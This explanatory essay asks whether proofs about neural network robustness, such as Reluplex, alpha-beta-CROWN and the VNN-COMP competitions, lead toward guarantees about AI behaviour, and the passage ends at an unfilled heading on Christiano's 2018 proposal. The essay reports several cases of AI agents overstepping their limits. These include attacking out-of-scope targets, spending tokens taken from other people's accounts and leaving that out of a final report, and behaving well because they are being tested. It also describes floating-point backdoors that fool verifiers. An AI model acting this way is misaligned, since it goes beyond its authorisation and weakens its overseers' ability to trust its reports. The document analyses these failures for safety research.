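# Whether certifying the robustness of neural networks leads toward alignment guarantees

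## What a robustness certificate proves and what an alignment guarantee would have to prove

A neural network is a function with many adjustable weights, which a training procedure sets by fitting examples. Nobody writes down the rule that the finished network follows, so engineers mostly learn its behaviour by running it. Neural network verification is the attempt to prove mathematically that a trained network has a stated property for every input in a stated set. Researchers call such a proof, which a program usually finds, a certificate. Since 2017, most certificates have concerned one modest property, that small changes to an input (typically the pixels of a photograph) cannot change the network's decision.

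People disagree about whether this work matters for AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as their overseers intend. On the stepping-stone view, it yields tools and methods that can later support guarantees about an AI system's conduct. On the dead-end view, it does not lead to such guarantees, because alignment needs different kinds of properties. The two sides disagree little about the theorems. Understanding where they do disagree requires a fairly exact idea of what a certificate proves today and what an alignment guarantee would have to prove.

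### The verification problem

A verification problem has three parts: a network f, a set X of inputs, and a specification, which is a precise condition that the output f(x) must satisfy. The verifier must show that f(x) meets the specification for every x in X, or find an x that violates it. X normally contains far more inputs than any computer could try, so testing some of them settles the question only if one fails.

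In *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning* (2017), Goodfellow and Papernot explained why this gap matters for security. A tester who finds n inputs that cause failure knows that there are at least n. Someone worried about an attacker needs a reason to believe that there are at most n, which more testing will not provide. They defined verification loosely, as "a compelling argument that the system will not misbehave" over a very broad range of circumstances. That definition fits a proof about pixels and would fit an alignment guarantee equally well.

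The standard instance of the problem is local robustness. A classifier computes a score for each class and picks the class with the highest score. For an input x0 that the network assigns to class c, let X be the set of all inputs that differ from x0 by at most ε in every coordinate. The specification is that class c still has the highest score, i.e. f_c(x) − f_j(x) > 0 for every other class j and every x in X. Researchers settled on this property because of adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered very slightly so that the network misclassifies them.

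Goodfellow and Papernot saw two limits in robustness certificates from the start. First, nobody can list all the points x0 around which a classifier's answer should stay the same, because nobody can foresee every natural input. Second, certificates use a small ball around each point because people agree that nothing important changes inside it, but the region where the answer should stay the same is larger and has no simple shape. They still expected any future guarantee against attackers to be based on formal verification, but allowed that there might never be a model that is both fully robust and accurate, in which case there would be nothing to verify.

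Formal methods, the older field that proves properties of software and circuits, uses a more general framework. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes a verifier that takes a model of the system S, a model of its environment E and a property Φ, and determines whether S satisfies Φ in E. If S does not, the verifier normally provides a counterexample. Local robustness fits this framework, but its environment consists only of an adversary who may change each input coordinate once, by up to ε.

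### A network with two hidden neurons

A small example shows how a program can prove something about infinitely many inputs. The network takes two numbers, x1 and x2, and computes

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
y = h1 + h2 − 1

where ReLU returns its argument if that is positive and zero otherwise. Say that the network answers "yes" when y > 0. At the input (1, 0) both hidden values are 1, so y = 1 and the answer is yes. Does it stay yes when each input moves by up to 0.1?

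Bound propagation computes, layer by layer, limits within which the network's values must lie. Its simplest form, interval bound propagation, keeps one lower and one upper limit for each value. Here x1 lies in [0.9, 1.1] and x2 in [−0.1, 0.1]. The sum x1 + x2 therefore lies in [0.8, 1.2], and so does the difference x1 − x2. Both are always positive, so ReLU doesn't change them, and y lies in [0.8 + 0.8 − 1, 1.2 + 1.2 − 1] = [0.6, 1.4]. The lower limit is above zero, which proves the property for every point in the square.

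With a perturbation of 0.4, the same steps put h1 and h2 in [0.2, 1.8] and y in [−0.6, 2.6]. The proof fails because that interval contains negative numbers, but the property is still true. Over this larger square, x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 never drop below 0.2, so both ReLUs pass their inputs through unchanged and y equals (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) − 1 = 2x1 − 1. The actual range of y is therefore [0.2, 1.8].

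The interval bound is loose because it lets h1 and h2 vary independently. h1 reaches 0.2 only when x2 is −0.4, and h2 reaches 0.2 only when x2 is +0.4. No single input does both, but the value −0.6 requires both. The method replaces the exact set of reachable values (a tilted square in the plane of h1 and h2) with a larger set that is easier to compute with (the upright square around it). This is called a relaxation. In this network, the interval method gives a lower limit of 1 − 4ε at perturbation ε, so it proves the property only for ε below 0.25. The true minimum is 1 − 2ε, so the property holds for any ε below 0.5, twice the limit the method can prove.

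There are two ways to get a tighter bound. One is to carry each bound forward as an expression in x1 and x2 instead of as a pair of numbers. Then x2 cancels when the network adds h1 and h2, leaving 2x1 − 1, and the bound is exact. In larger networks, some ReLUs may be on for part of the input set and off for the rest. For those, the method encloses the bent ReLU curve between straight lines, which is again a relaxation, though usually a tighter one.

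The other way is to split the problem into pieces. If the range of x2 is halved and each half is treated separately, the interval method's lower limit rises from −0.6 to −0.2. A second halving raises it to 0, and a third gives all eight pieces a lower limit of 0.1, which proves the property. Splitting a problem and bounding each piece until all are settled is called branch and bound. It takes little computation with two inputs, but in networks of useful size the number of pieces can grow very rapidly, and the computation needed for exact answers was the field's first practical obstacle.

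A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. Interval propagation is sound because each step can only enlarge the set of values. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it can prove or disprove every property. Interval propagation is not complete, since it left the case of 0.4 open. Soundness makes a certificate worth having, but early tools sometimes gave it up to handle larger networks. Goodfellow and Papernot describe a verifier that could handle classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, by assuming that only some of the hidden units matter for each input. It could miss an adversarial example that worked through one of the ignored units.

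### What a guarantee about conduct would cover

An alignment guarantee would be a proof, or a comparably strong argument, that an AI system will not act against its overseers' intentions, even in situations nobody has tested.

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to add to ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* adds that the model pushed ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, sometimes tried to use outside tools or services when that could be unsafe, and was less accurate than its predecessor about what it had and had not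 done. In November the company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

"Stays within its authorized scope" is a fairly typical example of a property alignment researchers would like to guarantee. It differs from local robustness in who can write the specification, which inputs it must hold for, whether it concerns one output or a course of action, and whether it can be detected from outputs alone.

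Any engineer can write the specification for local robustness, which needs an input, a label and a radius. The scope of an agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself, using software tools) is harder to specify, because a user sets it in ordinary language and leaves part of it unsaid. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* summarises OpenAI's advice to developers, which is to tell the model to make reasonable, reversible assumptions and keep working, to stop and ask when the scope changes substantially, and to check before destructive or irreversible steps. A person understands this at once, but a verifier would need a definition of "reversible" that covers every action on every computer system the model can reach. The most cautious reading is not the right one, because an agent that stops at every doubt is useless. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls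 the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that GPT-6.1 Astra had improved at finishing its tasks, and that Jain called the balance between staying in scope and pushing through obstacles difficult.

Part of the property is easier to write down. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.1 Astra, the UK government's AI Security Institute tested it on simulated cyber-security tasks. Some of the instructions stated that anything not on a list of targets was out of scope. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that in some runs the model attacked other targets anyway, on the grounds that the act was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it. The lack of a formal definition was not the problem in those runs, since a program can check a target against a list.

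A robustness certificate covers the inputs in a ball around one point. A guarantee that an agent stays in scope would have to cover every request, document, web page and error message the agent might meet. Seshia and colleagues ran into this difficulty with a much simpler system, a self-driving car in rush-hour traffic, and doubted that anyone could even name all the variables in its environment. The usual remedy in formal methods is to describe the environment so broadly that the description includes everything that could happen and more. The researchers thought that, for traffic, this would produce too many false alarms to be useful in practice.

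Developers therefore test their models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists separate evaluations for respecting warnings, respecting automatic review and declining to exploit a honeypot, which is a deliberately planted temptation. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the same model adds a simulation of more than 54,000 programming tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It concludes that the new model is stronger at staying within its authorized scope. In AISI's simulations, however, GPT-6 Astra completed an unsanctioned attack through the software supply chain in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Eastern Eye. The two results do not contradict each other, because AISI tested a narrow kind of task without OpenAI's usual safeguards. They do illustrate the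 point about lower bounds, since each set of tests covers only the situations it contains and users will bring others.

A robustness certificate also concerns a single pass through the network, with one input and one output. Overstepping a scope usually takes several steps, each of which may look ordinary. Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical* describes a June 2026 incident with an internal research model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family. The model had to deploy a program on a cryptocurrency test network and could not get the free test tokens it needed. It wrote a script that derived accounts from publicly known recovery phrases, obtained 362 addresses, found one with enough funds and spent them. The tokens had no monetary value, but they were in somebody else's account, and the sequence as a whole was a breach because no one had permitted it. A specification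 that rules this out has to cover sequences of actions and the environment's responses to them. Formal methods has languages for such properties, and the frame of S, E and Φ can accommodate them, but a ball of pixels leaves out the environment, which is the part that matters here.

In the same incident, the model's final report omitted where the money had come from, and OpenAI discovered the episode only on 25 September, three months later. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports two further incidents that OpenAI rated critical and found or disclosed only after months. Local robustness is a property of a network's inputs and outputs alone. For an agent, it matters a good deal which outputs one counts. The report to the user hid the breach, but a complete record of the commands would have shown it. To that extent, scope is also a property of outputs, if a verifier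 could obtain all of them in all situations.

The harder problem is a model that behaves well because it is being tested. AISI noted that awareness of the simulation could have influenced some of the behavior it observed. Thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of such awareness than GPT-6 Astra. Two models can give identical outputs in every test and still behave differently outside the tests. Telling them apart requires either a proof that also covers behavior outside the tests or evidence from the models' internal workings, which input-output properties don't describe.

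### The two views and what would decide between them

Someone who holds the stepping-stone view can grant all these differences and still argue that robustness is a useful problem to work on. Any guarantee about untested situations makes a claim about every input in some set, and the system it concerns contains a learned function. Proving the guarantee therefore requires bounding a learned function over a set too large to enumerate. Local robustness is roughly the smallest such problem, so it is a sensible place to learn how. Formal methods provide a precedent. Seshia and colleagues attribute much of the field's success with hardware and software to general-purpose proof engines, such as programs that decide whether a logical formula can be true. These engines work regardless of what the formula is about, and chip designers now use verification routinely. On this view, the methods for producing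 robustness certificates carry over to alignment guarantees, even though the certificates themselves are not part of such guarantees.

The dead-end view starts from the fact that researchers chose local robustness because its specification was ready-made. The data set supplies the label, and everybody agrees that a small enough change to a picture should not matter. Without these, a verifier has nothing to check. Better verifiers can handle larger networks and larger perturbations, but they don't help anyone write a formula for "authorized", which depends on what a user meant and on who owns what. Seshia and colleagues themselves thought it might be impossible to write a formal specification for a component whose task involves a version of the Turing test, i.e. passing for a human in conversation, and much of what a language model does is of that sort. Robustness is also neutral about conduct.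 A certificate proves only that the answer stays the same under small changes, so an agent that oversteps its scope in response to a request, and to every slight rewording of that request, is perfectly robust.

That last argument is correct, but it counts against the view that robustness is part of alignment. It has less force against the claim that methods carry over to alignment. That claim combines three separate ones, that the algorithms carry over, that the training methods do, and that the practice of writing specifications does. Each needs its own evidence, because any of them could be true while the others are false.

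The way to test the algorithms is to run them on other input sets, properties and kinds of network, and see whether the bounds stay tight enough to prove anything. The mathematics doesn't restrict them to small balls. ReLU(z) is never less than z, so in the two-neuron network h1 + h2 is at least 2x1, and y is at least 2x1 − 1 for every input. The network therefore answers yes whenever x1 exceeds 0.5, however large x2 is. This proof covers an unbounded set of inputs, using the same kind of straight-line bound as the local proof. Whether the method scales is an open question, because the slack that a relaxation introduces in one layer passes into the next and can grow there.

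The claim about training rests on the fact that some networks are easier to verify than others that do the same job. On the square with perturbation 0.4, a network that computes y = 2·ReLU(x1) − 1 gives the same outputs as the example network, but plain intervals yield its exact range, [0.2, 1.8]. Certified training trains a network so that a verifier can prove the desired property of it, which in effect steers the weights towards networks that are easier to verify. Seshia and colleagues called for something similar in 2017, when they proposed systems that are correct by construction, with training that uses the specification. Two questions about certified training are how much it reduces ordinary performance and whether it works for properties other than an unchanging label.

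The claim about specifications is the least obvious, and it became the main point of dispute over a 2018 proposal to use verification for worst-case performance. Seshia and colleagues offered a way around the problem in the case of the car. Nobody can define a pedestrian in logic, but one can require the car to keep a minimum distance from every object, which is a property of the whole vehicle and can be stated without reference to its neural networks. Some of an agent's scope can be specified in the same way, such as which machines it may contact and which accounts it may spend from. It is uncertain whether the rest can be, and work on pixel balls gave researchers little practice at it because they never had to write a difficult specification.

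This is also the claim on which most depends, because without a specification there is nothing to prove, however fast the algorithms or easily verified the networks. A specification is useful even without a verifier. A list of permitted machines, for example, can go straight into a firewall. Seshia and colleagues also wanted designers to identify which assumptions about the system's surroundings a proof relies on, so that the system can monitor them while it runs.

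## Aircraft collision-avoidance networks and the verifiers that grew from them

Some of the earliest proofs about neural networks built for practical use concerned those for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. ACAS Xu chooses one of five advisories (clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right) based on the distance and angle to another aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading and both aircraft's speeds. Its developers first stored the advisories in a lookup table of over 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified avionics hardware. They then trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 megabytes. Each network handles one combination of the previous advisory and the time left until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

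Engineers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network also gives advice in every situation between the simulated ones. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) set out to prove statements that covered those situations too. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers, whereas earlier verifiers that made no simplifying assumptions could handle only networks with 10 to 20 hidden neurons.

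One requirement was that a network must never advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. The team's solver, Reluplex, proved this for all 42 networks to which the requirement applied, in just under eight hours in total. Another requirement was that when the aircraft are far apart vertically and the last advisory was "weak left", the network should advise either "weak left" again or "clear of conflict". After 11 hours the solver found an input that broke this rule. The network's output there differed from the lookup table's, as simulations had already suggested, and the team planned to have the network retrained.

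The team also expected that "clear of conflict" would never get the worst score of the five advisories when the intruder was distant and much slower. Reluplex found counterexamples in 35 of 36 networks. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their last advisory, even if the intruder is far away. The researchers judged this behaviour acceptable, so the verifier had exposed a mistake in the requirement. One proof about a single network took 50 hours, and the solver ran out of time on another property.

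*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) reports that the engineers who designed the collision-avoidance software wrote these requirements. The requirements describe what the system is meant to do over large regions of its input space. Katz and colleagues also ran perturbation tests, but only around five points. The engineers had two advantages that the designers of a language model lack. Every input is a physical quantity, so "straight ahead" is an interval of angles, and the lookup table already held an answer to compare with the network's. However, the proofs cover only the advice the network gives, and Katz and colleagues left it to later work to show that an aircraft that follows the advice avoids a collision.

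### Why exact answers are expensive

Katz and colleagues proved that verification is NP-complete for ReLU networks. A problem is in NP if a proposed solution is easy to check. Here, a proposed solution is an input that supposedly violates the property, and one checks it by running the network on it. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, meaning a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

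The proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. In the puzzle, called 3-SAT, one must make each variable true or false so that every clause in a list holds, where a typical clause is "a or not b or c". Write true as 1 and false as 0. Then

1 − ReLU(1 − (a + (1 − b) + c))

equals 1 if the clause holds and 0 if it doesn't. The sum of n such expressions reaches n only when all n clauses hold, so a verifier that can tell whether the output ever reaches n has solved the puzzle. The inputs also have to stay at 0 or 1, although a network accepts anything in between, so the construction needs an extra output to enforce this. (The expression printed in the paper for this step also lets through values in the middle, but x − ReLU(2x − 1), required to be zero, does the job.)

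Verification is hard because each ReLU can be either active (it passes its input on) or inactive (it returns zero). Once a solver fixes the state of every ReLU, the network becomes a linear function, and linear programming can quickly check whether the property holds. But 300 ReLUs have 2^300 combinations of states, a 91-digit number.

Splitting on these states can prove a property that bounds computed without splitting cannot. The two-neuron network from the previous section, y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2) − 1, is an example. The property to prove is that y stays below 2.25 when both inputs move by up to 0.6 around (1, 0). The sum and the difference of the inputs then range from −0.2 to 2.2, so each ReLU may be in either state. Plain intervals give an upper limit of 3.4 for y, and drawing a straight line above each ReLU gives 2.3, which is still too high. Splitting treats each combination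 of states separately. If both ReLUs are active, y equals 2x1 − 1 and is at most 2.2. If only one is active, y is at most 1.2, and if neither is, y is −1. Every case lies below 2.25, which proves the property.

Reluplex puts off such splits for as long as it can. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programming, which searches for values that satisfy a set of equations and limits by repairing one violation at a time. Reluplex treats the values before and after a ReLU as two separate variables, lets them be inconsistent temporarily, and repairs them like any other violation. It splits only after repairing the same pair five times. Meanwhile, it keeps tightening the limits on all variables. The researchers often saw that splitting on about a tenth of the ReLUs was enough to fix the state of all the others, which is why the method finished.

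Later verifiers kept the splitting but mostly replaced the linear programming. A team led from the University of Illinois develops the most successful one, α,β-CROWN. It is a branch-and-bound program that computes bounds by propagating linear limits through the network, and α and β stand for two ways of tightening those bounds. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes α,β-CROWN and its competitors.

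The first concerns ReLUs whose state is still open. Any line through zero with a slope α between 0 and 1 lies on or below the ReLU curve, so the verifier can choose any slope in that range. In the example above, slope 0 for both ReLUs gives a lower limit of −1 for y, while slope 1 gives −0.2, which is exact. α,β-CROWN searches for good slopes by gradient ascent, the kind of optimisation used to train networks.

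The verifier uses β after a split. Suppose one branch assumes z ≥ 0 for some neuron's input z. Within that branch, subtracting βz from the output, for any β ≥ 0, cannot raise it, so a lower bound on the reduced output is also a lower bound on the real one. A well-chosen β lets the bound account for the split without a linear program. Nearly all of this is matrix arithmetic, which graphics processors (GPUs) can do for many branches at once.

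### What the competitions measure

VNN-COMP has compared verifiers on common hardware every year since 2020. Each benchmark is a set of related instances, and each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. α,β-CROWN came first in 2024 (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024, *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*), in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) and again in 2026. The regular track grew from 12 benchmarks in 2024 to 16 in 2025 and 24 in 2026. Marabou, whose 2024 team included two of Reluplex's authors, came third in 2024 and was not among the ranked tools in 2025 or 2026.

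The ACAS Xu networks are still on the list, which allows a direct comparison with 2017. In 2026 three tools settled all 186 instances in the benchmark within the limit of 116 seconds each, including the property on which Reluplex had timed out and the one that had taken it 50 hours. Part of the gain is due to better hardware, but a speedup of more than 1,500 times on the 50-hour property suggests that the algorithms also improved a great deal.

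Across the regular track, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 instances, or 94 per cent, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. SuperSimple, an intentionally minimal entry that searches for counterexamples and computes bounds but never splits, settled 1,551.

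The 94 per cent figure depends on which benchmarks are included. Participants propose many of the benchmarks and vote on which ones enter the regular track. Almost a third of the instances come from a single benchmark of sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters (adjustable weights) each. α,β-CROWN settled 38 of the 60 instances in another benchmark, which deliberately mixes difficulty levels and uses image networks trained to be easy to verify. The benchmarks also change from year to year, so the percentage does not measure progress. Ladner and colleagues list a fixed set of benchmarks for tracking progress as one of the improvements still to make.

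The largest network on the 2026 list is VGGNet-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. The properties to be verified cover changes to anywhere from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. Size alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN settled 20 of 21 instances on a set of image generators with up to 68 million parameters, but each of those networks has only five inputs to vary. The benchmark for transformers, the architecture behind language models, contains two image classifiers with two and three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. Its designers kept them shallow and narrow because transformers are hard to verify.

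GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020, and Kimi K2, an open-weight language model from 2025, has about a trillion. OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the sizes of their current models. A trillion parameters is roughly 7,000 times the size of VGGNet-16 and 13 million times the size of the larger transformer in the benchmark. The gap for transformers is more relevant, because VGGNet-16 is a simpler kind of network and some of its instances let only one pixel vary. Reading the gap to VGGNet-16 against the 10,000-fold growth in verified networks over nine years therefore makes verifiers seem closer to handling large language models than they are.

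The organizers conclude that GPU-based bound propagation with branch and bound remains the best approach. They want harder benchmarks, less tuning of tools to each benchmark and more rigorous checks of soundness. In the introduction to their report, they still call neural network verification an open problem.

### Properties of more than one network

Verifiers read properties from files written in VNN-LIB, the competition's specification language. Version 1.0 could describe limits on the inputs and outputs of a single run of one network, which is enough for local robustness and the ACAS Xu requirements. Cordeiro and colleagues pointed out that it cannot express properties that relate two networks, and that comparing two runs of the same network requires special tooling. It was also clumsy, since a robustness condition that takes one line of mathematics filled a couple of thousand lines of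 VNN-LIB.

Benchmark designers got around these limits by altering the networks. For a benchmark on electric power systems, they had to build the physical constraints into the network as extra layers, because the language had no sines or cosines. For a benchmark on taxiing aircraft, they passed the inputs through to the output so that one condition could include both.

Version 2.0, released in 2026, has a formal grammar and a type system. It allows nonlinear arithmetic and several networks in one property. One simple use is checking monotonicity, the requirement that a larger input never produce a smaller output, which involves comparing two runs. Katz and colleagues had already tried a similar comparison in 2017 to find out whether a network was robust everywhere, not just near chosen points. They encoded two copies of the network and checked whether two nearby inputs could give clearly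 different outputs. This worked only for small networks, because the second copy doubles the number of ReLUs and the search covers the whole input domain.

All the regular benchmarks of 2026 came in both versions of the language, but four of the six extended-track benchmarks, including one on the monotonicity of ACAS Xu networks, came only in version 2.0. α,β-CROWN had the top score on all six, which suggests that bound propagation carried over to the new properties without a new kind of algorithm. Scores are relative to the other tools, however, so they don't show how many instances it settled. PyRAT, which came third, could handle relations between inputs and networks because its method already tracked how values depend on one another.

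This is some of the better evidence for the stepping-stone view. Once a property can relate two networks, an older, trusted network can serve as the specification for a new one, with the two required to agree to within some tolerance over a given set of inputs. Nobody then has to define correct behaviour from scratch, which the dead-end view sees as the difficulty. The ACAS Xu lookup table had a similar role, though people had to inspect the differences themselves. The idea helps less with language models, because a new model is supposed to differ from its predecessor on many inputs, and someone still has to specify the inputs on which it must not.

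### Real numbers and finite precision

A certificate is a theorem about real numbers, but computers calculate with floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits and round off the rest. A verifier that rounds carelessly can certify a false property. Reluplex ran in floating point because exact arithmetic would have been at least ten times slower. It measured the accumulated error at intervals, but Katz and colleagues stated that this did not guarantee soundness. Many later tools round each lower bound down and each upper bound up, which keeps the bounds valid for the real-number network.

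Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, object that nobody runs the network in exact real-number arithmetic. In the usual double precision, with rounding downwards, 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 gives 0, because 2^53 + 1 needs one more binary digit than the format has. Reordered as 2^53 − 2^53 + 1, the sum gives 1. The order of additions depends on how the hardware and software are optimized for speed, and it can even change from run to run. A few neurons that compute such a sum can therefore act as a switch that flips with the order of additions.

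Szász and colleagues used the order and precision of operations to build networks with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in a particular deployment environment. Every verifier they tested failed to bound what these networks actually computed. Exact arithmetic inside the verifier would not help, because it would only describe the real-number network more accurately. They mention fixed-point arithmetic, whose rounding error has a known limit, as a possible solution. They also argue that sound verification of the deployed network is computationally much harder.

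The result shows that a proof about a network's weights does not automatically hold for the running system. It does not mean that ordinary certificates are usually wrong, because an attacker has to plant such a backdoor and needs to know the environment. The case resembles a model that behaves well because it is being tested, except that the network passes a mathematical proof instead of a test.

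A milder form of the problem had already occurred in the competition. Earlier rules accepted a counterexample if it violated the property within a fixed numerical tolerance. A tolerance on the inputs enlarges the region being checked, so a property that was true could become false. One tool could then prove a property, another could refute it, and the rules could count both as correct. Since 2026 a counterexample must satisfy the input conditions exactly, and the organizers run it through a fixed version of a reference program. If the output misses the required condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the organizers don't count the result against a tool that claims a proof. They admit that the reference program also rounds, so cases very close to the boundary may still depend on numerical details.

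Wrong answers also arise from ordinary bugs. Brix and colleagues report that Marabou gave unsound results on the transformer benchmark in 2024 because the commercial optimizer it uses could report that no counterexample existed when one was expected. In 2026 the organizers counted 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one for α,β-CROWN. These counts are probably too low, because nobody knows the right answer for most instances, and a false proof goes unnoticed if no tool finds a counterexample.

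*Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) therefore constructs instances whose answer can be derived on paper. In one design, the first layers map the entire input region to a single point, so the output is constant however large the rest of the network is. These instances exposed several problems with numerical tolerances and a bug in popular verifiers. A more lasting remedy would be for each verifier to output a proof that a small independent program can check, which Ladner and colleagues name as a long-term goal for the competition. Until then, trusting a certificate requires trusting the large, frequently changing program that produced it.

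### How the two sides read the record

Supporters of the stepping-stone view can point to the field's history, which follows the pattern the view predicts. Cordeiro and colleagues recall that verification started with controllers for autonomous systems and took up robustness later. In the first well-known case, aircraft collision avoidance, engineers cared about the requirements, and verification exposed both a faulty network and a faulty requirement. Work on image classifiers then helped to produce much faster tools, which can now prove or disprove the aircraft properties in under two minutes. The same tools are also applied to controller stability and power systems.

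On the dead-end view, the same record shows that ACAS Xu was a special case, with five physically meaningful inputs and a complete table of approved answers. Solvers have become faster at proving its requirements, but the requirements have not changed since 2017, and nothing in the competition reports suggests that anyone has found a way to write comparable ones for open-ended behaviour. Most of the large networks on the list are still tested on some version of whether small changes to an image alter the answer.

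The stepping-stone side has the stronger case on algorithms, at least for networks with few inputs, but the record on specifications favours the other side. The benchmark of sentence classifiers is a good example because it comes closest to addressing how an AI system should behave. Some of its instances concern a chatbot's duty to disclose that it is not human. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a small network then decides whether the user is asking if the chatbot is human. The input set is the smallest box containing the numbers for a sentence and its rewordings, and the verifier proves that the small network gives the same answer throughout the box. The proof does not cover the language model that produces the numbers, so there is no guarantee for a rewording that the model places outside the box.

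## The 2018 proposal to use verification for worst-case performance

In February 2018 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, suggested how one might prove things about an AI system's behaviour without first defining good behaviour in a formula. His blog post, *Techniques for optimizing worst-case performance*, discusses three techniques that might keep a trained system from ever failing catastrophically. In adversarial training, an adversary (usually a second AI system) searches for inputs on which the first system fails, and the developers train the first system on those inputs. Transparency means looking inside the model to see how it arrives at its outputs. The third technique is verification, for which Christiano cited Reluplex and a paper on certified defences against adversarial examples.

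Adversarial training, like all testing, may stop too early to find every failure. Christiano imagined that finding the Nth failure takes 2^N seconds, so the twentieth would take 12 days and the thirtieth 34 years. The world is far more complex than any training procedure and would keep producing failures that the adversary never reached. A certificate would rule out all such failures at once.

### Which failures the proof should exclude

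Christiano hoped to eliminate malign failures in the worst case, but he thought it neither necessary nor possible to eliminate benign ones. In a malign failure, the system remains competent but applies its intelligence to a goal that nobody intended. He called a failure benign if the system performs badly because it doesn't know how to handle a new situation. Its behavior may then be erratic or serve an outside attacker.

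By this definition, an ordinary adversarial example is a benign failure. Christiano therefore saw little value in robustness certificates themselves, but wanted to use the methods behind them to verify a different property. This makes his post an unusually pure statement of the stepping-stone view.

He admitted that the line between the two kinds can blur. A system might predict what a person wants, then search all possible strategies for the one that best satisfies that prediction. If the prediction is slightly wrong, the system uses its full ability to pursue the wrong aim, and a small error becomes a malign failure. He hoped that corrigibility would make the line sharper. A corrigible system tries to keep people in control of it, whatever else it gets wrong. The *AI Alignment 2018–19 Review* (2020) calls corrigibility a particularly easy property to verify, because conceptually it does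 not seem to depend on the domain in which the system works. That seems optimistic, since a verifier would still need a formula for corrigibility.

Christiano used an overseer in place of a formula. The overseer was a person with enough AI assistance to be considerably smarter than the model in training. The aim was a model that never gives an output the overseer would call catastrophic after seeing both the input and the output. This resembles local robustness in that both are input-output properties.

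### Three ways round a missing specification

He saw two obstacles to verifying such a property. One was complexity, because it is very hard to prove anything about a model that does interesting computation. He considered this "not clearly doomed" as long as developers can train the model to be easy to verify and it satisfies the property with room to spare. The other was specification, which at first sight looked to him like an unfixable deal-breaker. He offered three approaches to it but thought none was satisfactory by itself.

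The most direct approach is to train a model of the overseer and use it as the specification. Someone must still trust the overseer model, but it can be much slower than the system it checks because nobody has to run it after the proof is done. Verification would then be a way to get a fast model that is as reliable as the slow one.

A related approach builds trust in steps through amplification, in which a person answers a question too hard for one person by splitting it up and giving the parts to copies of an AI model. If developers already trust a small model, they can also trust a slower, more capable overseer made of many copies of it working together. They train a fast model to imitate this overseer, verify that the two agree, and use copies of the new model to build the next overseer. For the first step, Christiano suggested restricting the questions to a narrow range, using weaker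 models, or starting from a simple, explicit core of reasoning instead of a human. Each proof would normally show agreement only to within some tolerance, and these tolerances can add up because the next overseer consults many copies of the new model.

The third approach, which he called "verification" without specification (the quotation marks are his), starts from a different description of what a verifier does. In the two-neuron network with perturbation 0.4, for example, an ordinary adversary chooses x1 and x2 within the permitted square and tries to push y to zero or below. It fails because the lowest value it can reach is 0.2. Proving this by brute force would require checking every point in the square.

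In the relaxed problem, the adversary ignores the inputs and sets each hidden value directly, anywhere between 0.2 and 1.8. It wins by picking h1 = h2 = 0.2, which makes y = −0.6, but no permitted input produces those values. The relaxation makes the adversary's search trivial, but it also lets the adversary beat a network that has no fault. Adding the linear bound h1 + h2 ≥ 2x1 rules out this false attack, and the certificate is now that single inequality instead of an infinite list.

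Verifying a network is thus the same computation as defending it against an adversary with extra powers. Christiano suggested keeping the relaxed adversary but replacing the formula y > 0 with a catastrophe checker, which recognises a catastrophe when shown one. Anyone can apply y > 0 to the pair (0.2, 0.2), but an overseer who judges inputs and outputs has nothing to examine, because no input leads to that pair. Someone would therefore have to extend the checker to internal states that never occur, and the post does not explain how. Christiano added that the result would have "a subtle statistical interpretation" and would no longer be a traditional certificate.

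### The objection and the reply

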